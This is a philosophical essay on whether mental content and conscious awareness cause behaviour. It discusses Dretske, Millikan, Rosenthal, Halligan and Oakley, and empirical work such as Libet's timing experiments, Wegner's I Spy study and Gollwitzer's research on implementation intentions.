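Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause. When someone moves a computer mouse, that movement is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse has that result rather than another. Dretske claims that biological events trigger an animal's behaviour, while facts about what its states represent can be structuring causes. For example, the sight of a caterpillar triggers a bird's turn, and what the bird's internal state indicates explains why the bird is wired to turn.

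*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that critics complained Dretske had explained only why a given type of state causes a given type of movement. They wanted to know how content helps to cause each particular movement. The paper argues for extending his account of behaviour to mental states themselves.

Dretske conceded much of the complaint. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, quotes him as accepting that an event that lacked the meaning but was otherwise the same would have exactly the same effects. Philosophers compare this to money. A shopkeeper accepts a twenty-dollar note because of how it looks, so a good forgery works just as well. But shopkeepers accept notes that look like that only because most of them are genuine.

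Dretske answered that behaviour is more than movement. He wanted to explain "not A, not B, but A's causing B", where A is an inner state and B is the movement it produces. Two women may be running in exactly the same way, one to escape a rhinoceros and the other to win a race. To say what each is doing, we have to say why her inner states lead to running, and that depends on the history of those states.

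Lalor thinks that Dretske conceded too much. He imagines a man, Thrifty Theo, who wants charcoal briquettes for his grill without quite knowing what briquettes are. Theo looks up a dealer and buys what the dealer sells him. If that dealer had closed, Theo would have gone elsewhere and made different movements, but he would still have come home with briquettes. Lalor argues that what Theo's desire is about therefore explains his behaviour better than any description of his nerve cells could. A content epiphenomenalist can grant that this is the better explanation for most purposes, but will add that whichever shop Theo goes to, nerve cells move his legs at every step, and they do it in the same way whatever his desire is about.

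One can also question whether indication did the structuring. An electrician puts a metal strip in a thermostat because he knows that its bending indicates the temperature, but nobody had such knowledge about the bird's brain state. A few encounters with particular caterpillars, each followed by sickness, connected that state to the bird's muscles. The general fact that the state indicates striped caterpillars explains why those encounters went as they did, but it had no influence on the bird's brain apart from them.

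### What past states did for their users

Another philosopher, Ruth Millikan, bases content on a longer history, that of natural selection. She holds that words such as "belief" and "desire" classify things by their biological purpose, as "heart" does. A diseased heart that can no longer pump is still a heart, because hearts were selected for pumping. Similarly, a false belief still counts as a belief.

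Millikan uses honeybee dances as an example. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the direction and length of its run correspond to the direction and distance of the flowers. Other bees use the dance to find them. Bees still dance and follow dances because, in the past, following a dance that matched the flowers' location brought back nectar. On Millikan's account, this history makes a dance *about* the place where the nectar is, because a signal's content depends on what earlier signals of its kind did for those who used them. If thoughts get their content this way, we should expect them to mostly suit what people do, because states that never suited anyone's actions would have had no content.

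But a state's history cannot itself make a nerve cell fire. Suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a perfect copy of a living man. The copy has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's account his states are not about anything. Yet under a dark sky he will reach for an umbrella just as the original would. Most people find it hard to believe that he has no thoughts. Some of Millikan's defenders reply that intuitions about such cases are no guide to what thoughts are, just as they would be no guide to the chemistry of water. That reply may save her theory of content, but it doesn't support the claim that content causes the act, because on her theory the copy acts the same way without any content.

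Both accounts explain why the present wiring exists, but neither shows that content causes a particular act. This matters less for the selection argument, which is about why a capacity spread, and so about how the wiring arose. If past brain states had indicated other things, or had failed to correspond to anything, people today would have different brains and would do different things. In that sense, what our ancestors' thoughts were about has affected behaviour. But Dretske and Millikan assume from the start that a belief is a brain state with effects. An epiphenomenalist who thinks beliefs are something extra can object that they have explained the brain state and left out the thought.

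Abstract thought is a further difficulty, especially for Dretske. One state indicates another if the first never occurs without the second. Seven is prime whatever happens, so by this definition every brain state indicates that seven is prime. Although indication can distinguish a state about striped caterpillars from one about green ones, it cannot distinguish a thought about seven from a thought about eleven.

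Millikan's bee example suggests a better approach. A dance can be about a patch of flowers that no bee has ever visited, because it follows the same rule as earlier dances that worked. Similarly, the engineer has never thought about this particular beam before, but she builds the thought from familiar parts in familiar ways. Only the way of combining the parts needs a history of success. Some of that history may be very old. Fitelson and Sober remark that the same rule of logic, inferring "that" from "if this, then that" and "this", may serve for avoiding tigers and for doing quantum physics. The rest is recent, and includes the sums that the engineer got wrong at school and had to redo.

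## Could thinking guide action while awareness of it does nothing?

Suppose the content of the engineer's thoughts does help to determine what she draws. She is also aware of those thoughts, and could tell a colleague who interrupted her that she was worrying about the beam. But her reasoning might have led to the same drawing without this awareness, just as people sometimes give up on a problem and have the answer come to them later.

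Someone who believes this can still accept the conclusion of the selection argument, but she denies that selection favoured conscious thinking because it was conscious.

### A by-product of talk

The philosopher Rosenthal (2008) holds a view of this kind in *Consciousness and its function*. He calls a thought conscious when the thinker is aware of having it, and he takes this awareness to be a second thought, namely that one is having the first. When the engineer thinks that the beam is too thin, her thought is conscious if she also thinks, without having to infer it from her own behaviour, that she thinks so. People are rarely aware of the second thought, since that would take a third.

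Rosenthal's main argument is that the content of thoughts makes reasoning rational. A thought about a favourite food makes someone want some because of what the thought is about. Thoughts have content whether or not anyone is aware of them, so a chain of them can be rational either way. People can also correct mistakes without this awareness. If a faulty step produces a belief that conflicts with a person's other beliefs, the conflict can lead her to drop that belief without inspecting each step.

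Rosenthal also relies on experiments by the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis, in which people facing complicated consumer choices chose better when they had not deliberated consciously. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the test with a much larger group in 2015 and found no such advantage. This weakens Rosenthal's argument only slightly, because it requires awareness to be useless, not to make choices worse.

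Dijksterhuis himself found that conscious reasoning works better for tasks with explicit rules, such as adding up a column of figures. Rosenthal argues that people apply these rules best in words because they learn them in words. Putting a thought into words also makes it conscious, because anyone who can say "it is raining" could as easily say "I think it is raining". Using words would then produce both the better sums and the awareness, without the awareness improving the sums.

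Rosenthal also explains how thoughts could have become conscious without any benefit from it. People who could already speak wanted to understand why others talked and acted as they did, and came to suppose that others had thoughts and desires. They then applied the idea to themselves, at first inferring their own thoughts from what they said and did. With practice the inference became automatic. Eventually, if a woman was merely inclined to say "the spring has dried up", she would think that she believed it, and from then on her thoughts were conscious. On this account, understanding minds helped people get on with each other, but being immediately aware of their own thoughts had no use.

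Rosenthal allows that awareness of our thoughts has effects, so his view is not epiphenomenalism. He says only that these effects are too small, too varied or too neutral to amount to a function. Awareness would then be like the colour of the brain, which has effects but no function.

Rosenthal grants that immediate awareness of one's thoughts might come faster and more often than awareness inferred from behaviour. This makes the view harder to defend, because faster awareness can be an advantage. A woman might tell her sister, "I think there is water at the far spring, but I haven't been there since the rains." This is better advice than a flat statement that there is water, and she can give it because she knows, in the middle of a conversation, that she merely believes it. Rosenthal could answer that her uncertainty would show in a hesitant voice, which would warn the sister equally well.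 The dispute is then about how much people gain by being able to comment on their own thoughts, and nobody has measured that.

### The story the brain tells

The psychologists Oakley and Halligan go further than Rosenthal. They hold that an unconscious system does all the reasoning and puts together a "personal narrative", which awareness merely accompanies. In *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine* (Halligan and Oakley, 2021), a shorter account of the model they proposed in 2017, they compare awareness to the redness of blood, which results from how the body carries oxygen but has no function itself.

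Part of their evidence is that people are aware of little of the brain's work. In speech, the tongue may change shape twelve times a second, and a minute of talk can involve ten to fifteen thousand events in the nerves and muscles. Speakers are aware of none of this and hear only the result. But few people ever thought that awareness directed the tongue. Awareness could still affect what a speaker decides to say, just as a factory's owner can decide what the factory makes without knowing how the machines work.

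According to Halligan and Oakley, the brain can pass parts of the narrative on to other people, mainly through speech, and the listeners can change their plans accordingly. Over time, a group builds up a store of shared ideas and skills. They think this ability to communicate the narrative, "and not personal awareness per se", gave individuals an evolutionary advantage. Parts of the narrative also go into each person's memory of her own life.

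It is hard to see how such a narrative could have no effect on behaviour. Halligan and Oakley call it passive, but they also say that its contents can start changes in other people once they hear them. A ship's log does not steer the ship while someone is writing it, but it affects where ships go if the crew consult it before setting a course or send a copy to another ship. Similarly, a woman whose narrative includes the fact that the far spring has water may tell her sister, who walks there and brings some back for both of them. Halligan and Oakley can consistently say only that the narrative does not control the brain while the brain is composing it. They agree with the defenders of the selection argument that the thoughts people tell one another were useful because of their effects on behaviour.

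Awareness is then the only part that does nothing. If it has no effects, the brain would compose and tell exactly the same story without it, including the parts about being aware. Epiphenomenalists face the same objection about reports of pain, and Halligan and Oakley could use William Robinson's reply to it.

Their account of thoughts is less consistent. They assume that psychological states are states of the nervous system and help shape what people do, but they also describe thoughts as by-products that have no influence on behaviour or the brain. If the thought that the beam is too thin is a brain process that leads to a new drawing, it is not a by-product in that sense. The model makes better sense if only awareness is a by-product.

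### Libet's clock

The best-known evidence that awareness comes too late to affect action is from experiments on simple movements. In the early 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a point revolve on a clock face. Afterwards they reported where the point had been when they first became aware of intending to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a gradual build-up of electrical activity in the brain before a voluntary movement. The build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people dated their awareness to only about 200 milliseconds before it, so the brain seemed to start preparing about a third of a second before they were aware of intending to move.

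Later experiments found earlier signs of decisions in the brain. Mathieson reports that Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains while they chose which of two buttons to press. The researchers could predict the choice from activity up to ten seconds before the conscious decision, with 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) used electrodes inside the brain to predict decisions to press a key with 80 per cent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before people were aware of deciding.

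Halligan and Oakley conclude that awareness arrives too late to cause the act. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard gave the reasoning in 2005, writing that a conscious intention cannot cause our actions, "as a cause cannot occur after its effect". But in Libet's experiment the awareness came after the preparation began and before the movement. This order shows only that the awareness itself had causes, and the philosopher Alfred Mele has pointed out that something that has a cause can still be a cause. If snow delays a bus and a passenger misses her exam as a result, the delay made her miss it even though the snow caused the delay.

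To show that awareness had no effect, Libet would have needed evidence that the wrist would have moved without it. He did not believe this, since he thought people could call the movement off in the last fraction of a second. Rosenthal objects that the decision to call it off may also begin unconsciously and become conscious only after it has taken effect. This is possible, but Libet's experiment gives no evidence of it. Even if unconscious processes produced the decision, Mele's point applies again, because the decision could still have stopped the hand.

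### What the participants had already decided

As Nahmias points out, Libet's participants had also accepted the instructions beforehand and consciously decided to move spontaneously at some later time. The brain's preparation may have resulted from that decision. In addition, Libet told them not to plan their movements. Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs (2015), in *Conscious Thoughts and the Causation of Behavior*, object that planning is one of the few things conscious thought might have been useful for there. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about longer deliberation, such as when a woman lies awake deciding whether to resign.

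The reports may also be less exact than the timings suggest. Nahmias has asked people to lift a finger spontaneously several times and pay attention to how it feels. Some feel that they start the movement, some feel an urge come over them, and some notice wanting to move only after they have moved. Libet used "urge", "desire", "decision" and "intention" for what his participants were timing. If they were not all timing the same thing, an average of 200 milliseconds does not mean much.

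Bradford Stockdale (2022) raises a different difficulty, which Mathieson adopts. Participants could report when they became aware of an intention only if the awareness was reliably connected to the report. The obvious connection is that the awareness caused the report, in which case it had an effect. If it did not, the experimenters need another reason to trust the reported times, because their result depends on them. An epiphenomenalist can say that the same unconscious process caused both. Mathieson replies that this is an empirical claim and that its defenders have produced no evidence for it. So Libet's experiment cannot show that awareness has no effects at all. Awareness could still affect what people report without affecting the movement of the wrist.

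Later research has cast doubt on the readiness potential, which Libet took as a sign that the brain had already begun the movement. Aaron Schurger and two colleagues proposed in 2012 that it largely reflects random fluctuations. On their account, activity in the relevant part of the brain drifts up and down all the time, and someone who has agreed to move at a time of their choosing moves when the drift happens to cross a threshold. Researchers see the potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. Since each movement follows a crossing, the average slopes upwards beforehand, even though the activity was not bound to reach the threshold when the rise began.

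On this account, the brain commits to moving only at the end of the slope, much closer to when people say they became aware of their intention. Soon's result may have a similar explanation. A scan that predicts a choice correctly 60% of the time may be detecting a slight leaning towards one button, which the person could still go against.

Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) found that the potential also depends on what is at stake. They asked people to choose between charities. Some choices decided which charity would receive money, and others did not affect the donation. The usual build-up came before the choices that had no effect and was largely absent before those that did, so it is unsafe to generalise from flexing a wrist to deciding what to do.

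This also matters for Rosenthal, who identifies the readiness potential with the intention. On his interpretation, Libet's participants had an unconscious intention that started the movement and became conscious a little later. If the early part of the potential is only drift, it is not an intention, and the experiment gives no evidence of a delay between having an intention and being aware of it. There may still be such a delay, and his theory leads us to expect one, since it takes a second thought to make the first conscious.

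### The "I Spy" study

Wegner tried to make people feel they had willed something they had not done. In an experiment with Thalia Wheatley, published in 1999, a participant and a second person, secretly working for the experimenters, moved a computer mouse together. The cursor passed over a picture full of small objects, like those in the children's "I Spy" books. Every so often they had to stop, and the participant then rated how much she had intended to stop where they did.

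On some rounds the second person had secret instructions to steer the cursor to a particular object, such as a swan. The participant heard the word "swan" through headphones either before or after the cursor stopped. If she heard it one to five seconds beforehand, she tended to feel that she had intended to stop there. She felt this less if she heard it half a minute beforehand or just afterwards.

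Wegner concluded that people feel they have willed an act if a thought about it comes shortly before it, the thought fits the act, and they can see no other likely cause. He thought that we infer that our thoughts caused our acts, and that we can feel we willed an act we didn't cause or fail to notice that we caused one. For example, someone holding a Ouija board's pointer moves it without feeling that she does.

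The study is good evidence that the feeling of having willed something can be mistaken, but weak evidence that it is mistaken in ordinary cases, where nobody else has a hand on the mouse. Nahmias compares these mistakes to exceptions that stand out only because there is a rule. The experiment could not show that thoughts have no effect on action, because Wegner had arranged for someone else to move the mouse. He did not test whether thinking of a swan leads people to move towards a swan when they have the mouse to themselves.

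Wegner also cited operations in which surgeons stimulated the surface of the brain. Some patients moved and said they had not done it, while others gave a reason for moving. He saw this as further evidence that separate systems produce the act and the feeling of willing it. Nahmias suggests that the electrodes may have reached the chain of causes at different points. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg moves without the patient feeling that he willed it, but this does not show that he never moves his leg on purpose.

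### Planning when and where

The experiments psychologists most often contrast with Libet's are about planning. In the 1990s Peter Gollwitzer distinguished a goal, such as exercising more, from what he called an implementation intention, a plan of the form "when X happens, I will do Y". An example is "when I get home on Tuesday, I will put on my running shoes and go to the park".

Mathieson describes two of the studies. In one, women set a goal of examining their breasts for signs of cancer within the next month. Among those who strongly intended to do it, 100 per cent of the women who had also made a specific plan did it, against 53 per cent of those who had only the goal. The other study looked at whether students did twenty minutes of vigorous exercise in the following week. Of those left to themselves, 29 per cent did, compared with 39 per cent of those who had learned how exercise reduces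 the risk of heart disease and 91 per cent of those who had learned this and also made a plan.

In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 independent tests and found that making such plans had a medium to large effect on whether people achieved their goals. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests, they and Olivia Listrom again found that such plans help.

The effect is not always as large as in the exercise study. In a field experiment published in 2018, Mariana Carrera and colleagues had 877 members of a private gym either choose the days and times of their visits for the next two weeks or write down when they had exercised in the past two. Choosing in advance did not increase attendance. A plan to do something once may be easier to keep than a plan to do it several times a week. It may also matter that the gym members chose only days and times, whereas Gollwitzer's formula ties an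 action to a cue.

According to Gollwitzer, these plans work by linking a situation to an action, so that when the situation arises, the action starts quickly and doesn't need a conscious intention at that moment. A woman who planned on Friday to examine herself after Sunday's shower finishes the shower and begins. Her thinking on Friday leads her to do this, though the intention she feels just before beginning may do nothing. We would expect the same pattern if Libet's participants had carried out a decision they made when they heard the instructions.

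### Planning or awareness of planning

Mathieson uses the planning studies to argue that awareness of an intention affects what people do. He imagines a man who usually ignores the homeless person outside his supermarket, feels bad about it one evening, and resolves to offer food or drink the next time. The following Saturday, he does. Mathieson thinks it very implausible that an unconscious intention with the same content would have been as likely to make him act at that moment. He adds that everyone who made a plan in the experiments was conscious of making it, and that these people did much better than the control groups.

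But the people in the control groups were conscious of their intentions too. The women who had only a goal said what they intended. The experimenters varied how specific the intention was and whether it linked an action to a time and place. The studies are therefore good evidence that what people plan affects what they do, but they don't show whether awareness of the plan contributes anything. Mathieson himself makes this point in *Consciousness, Causation, and Confusion*, where he treats these studies like the one about cable television and says we would need a further argument.

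His further argument defends only access consciousness, and it depends on how he defines the term. Following the philosopher Daniel Stoljar, he takes an intention to be access conscious when its usual causal role is enhanced, for example when it is more likely to lead to the act. He says it would then be incoherent to suppose that an intention could have the enhanced role without being access conscious.

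If being conscious partly consists in being more likely to produce the act, conscious intentions will be more likely to produce it, and no experiment could have shown otherwise. The experiments do show that making a plan gives people intentions with this enhanced role. Rosenthal could accept that result. He calls an intention conscious if the person is aware of having it, and he could say that a plan becomes more effective because of its content and its links to a situation, whether or not the person is aware of having made it. Mathieson accepts that an intention might have the enhanced role without the person being aware of having it, and without it feeling like anything.

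### Baumeister's defence of conscious thought

Baumeister and his co-authors defend a broader claim. They searched for experiments in which researchers varied a conscious thought or feeling and then measured behaviour, and they found many. Athletes perform a movement better if they practise it both in imagination and physically than if they only practise it physically. In an appeal for bone marrow, people asked to imagine how guilty they would feel if they refused and a child died were more willing to donate, and took more of the first steps towards donating.

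In *On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action*, Baumeister, Lau and colleagues (2018) count a conscious thought as a cause of an act even if it is not the only cause, the first, or the nearest in time. It is enough that someone thinks about tomorrow and then acts differently tomorrow as a result. They report that the effects of conscious thought were mostly indirect, and that they never found a conscious thought producing behaviour without the help of unconscious processes. Direct conscious control often made performance worse, as when a player under pressure tries to control a stroke that she normally makes automatically.

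Most of this evidence has the same limitation as the planning studies. Asking people to imagine a child's death changes both what they think about and their awareness of thinking it. Baumeister and colleagues also use a definition of "cause" that makes this hard to notice. They borrow it from the philosopher John Mackie, for whom a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together are sufficient for the effect. Mackie acknowledged that factory hooters sounding in Manchester at five o'clock meet this definition as a cause of workers regularly leaving work in London, even though nobody in London can hear them and both events happen because it is five o'clock. Epiphenomenalists think awareness and action are related in the same way, so this definition cannot settle the dispute with them.

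Some of the experiments come closer to varying awareness itself. One group of researchers tested people's logical reasoning while a second task occupied their conscious minds. Performance fell to the level of guessing, whereas attempts to burden or engage unconscious processes made no difference. In another study, people under such a load tended to reject valid arguments with implausible conclusions, such as "all mammals can walk, whales are mammals, so whales can walk". Baumeister and colleagues conclude that logic requires conscious thought, and so does everything people do on the basis of logic, from science to law.

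This is evidence against the idea that unconscious processes can reason as well as conscious ones, at least when the reasoning has several steps. But a second task also takes up memory and attention. Someone trying to remember a string of numbers is still aware of the argument in front of her, and she may fail only because she can't hold all its steps in mind.

Baumeister and colleagues also offer a version of the selection argument. Conscious thought seems to involve widespread brain activity, which uses a lot of energy, and they find it implausible that it would have evolved without large benefits. As with thought in general, the energy use shows only that the brain activity was useful, unless awareness added a burden of its own. Rosenthal considers a similar objection from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who thinks that having a further thought about each of one's thoughts would be too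 great a burden to have evolved without a powerful benefit. Rosenthal doubts that the burden would be as great as Carruthers supposes, and adds that by-products sometimes spread even when they are a burden. The second reply is weaker, because a burdensome by-product lasts only if nothing can separate it from the useful trait.

The two sides agree that talking and conscious thought go together in humans, but they explain the connection in opposite ways. Baumeister and colleagues think that people need consciousness to form sentences and stories, and that the advantages of talking would be enough to explain why consciousness evolved. Rosenthal thinks talking came first and made thoughts conscious. Which side is right depends partly on whether people can form sentences without being aware of the thoughts they express. Baumeister and colleagues cite evidence that unconscious processes can handle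 single words but not whole sentences. If that is true of producing sentences as well as understanding them, it favours their explanation.

### Taking the awareness away

A direct test would keep the thought and remove the awareness. The psychologist Larry Jacoby and colleagues did something like this with words on a screen. They showed people a word such as "reason", then the letters "rea", and asked them to complete the letters to make any word except the one they had just seen. People who saw the word clearly mostly avoided it. When the word appeared too briefly for them to notice, they tended to write it.

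Awareness of the word seems to have affected what people wrote. Rosenthal replies that this does not show that their intentions had to be conscious, because they were told to avoid a word they had seen and, as far as they knew, they had not seen one. He is right about the intentions, but the experiment is still evidence that being aware of something can change what people do about it. However, a flash too brief for people to notice the word probably also leaves a weaker trace in the brain, and the weaker trace might explain the result. Mathieson notes that researchers face this problem with consciousness generally, because it is extremely hard to change without changing something else.

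The corresponding experiment for planning would give two groups the same plan but leave one group unaware of having it. Mathieson knows of no evidence that people carry out their goals as effectively with unconscious plans as with conscious ones. He argues that even if such evidence were found, a conscious plan might still work partly because it was conscious, since the evidence would show only that people can acquire plans in more than one way. If unconscious plans worked less well, Rosenthal could say that whatever prevented awareness had also weakened the plan.
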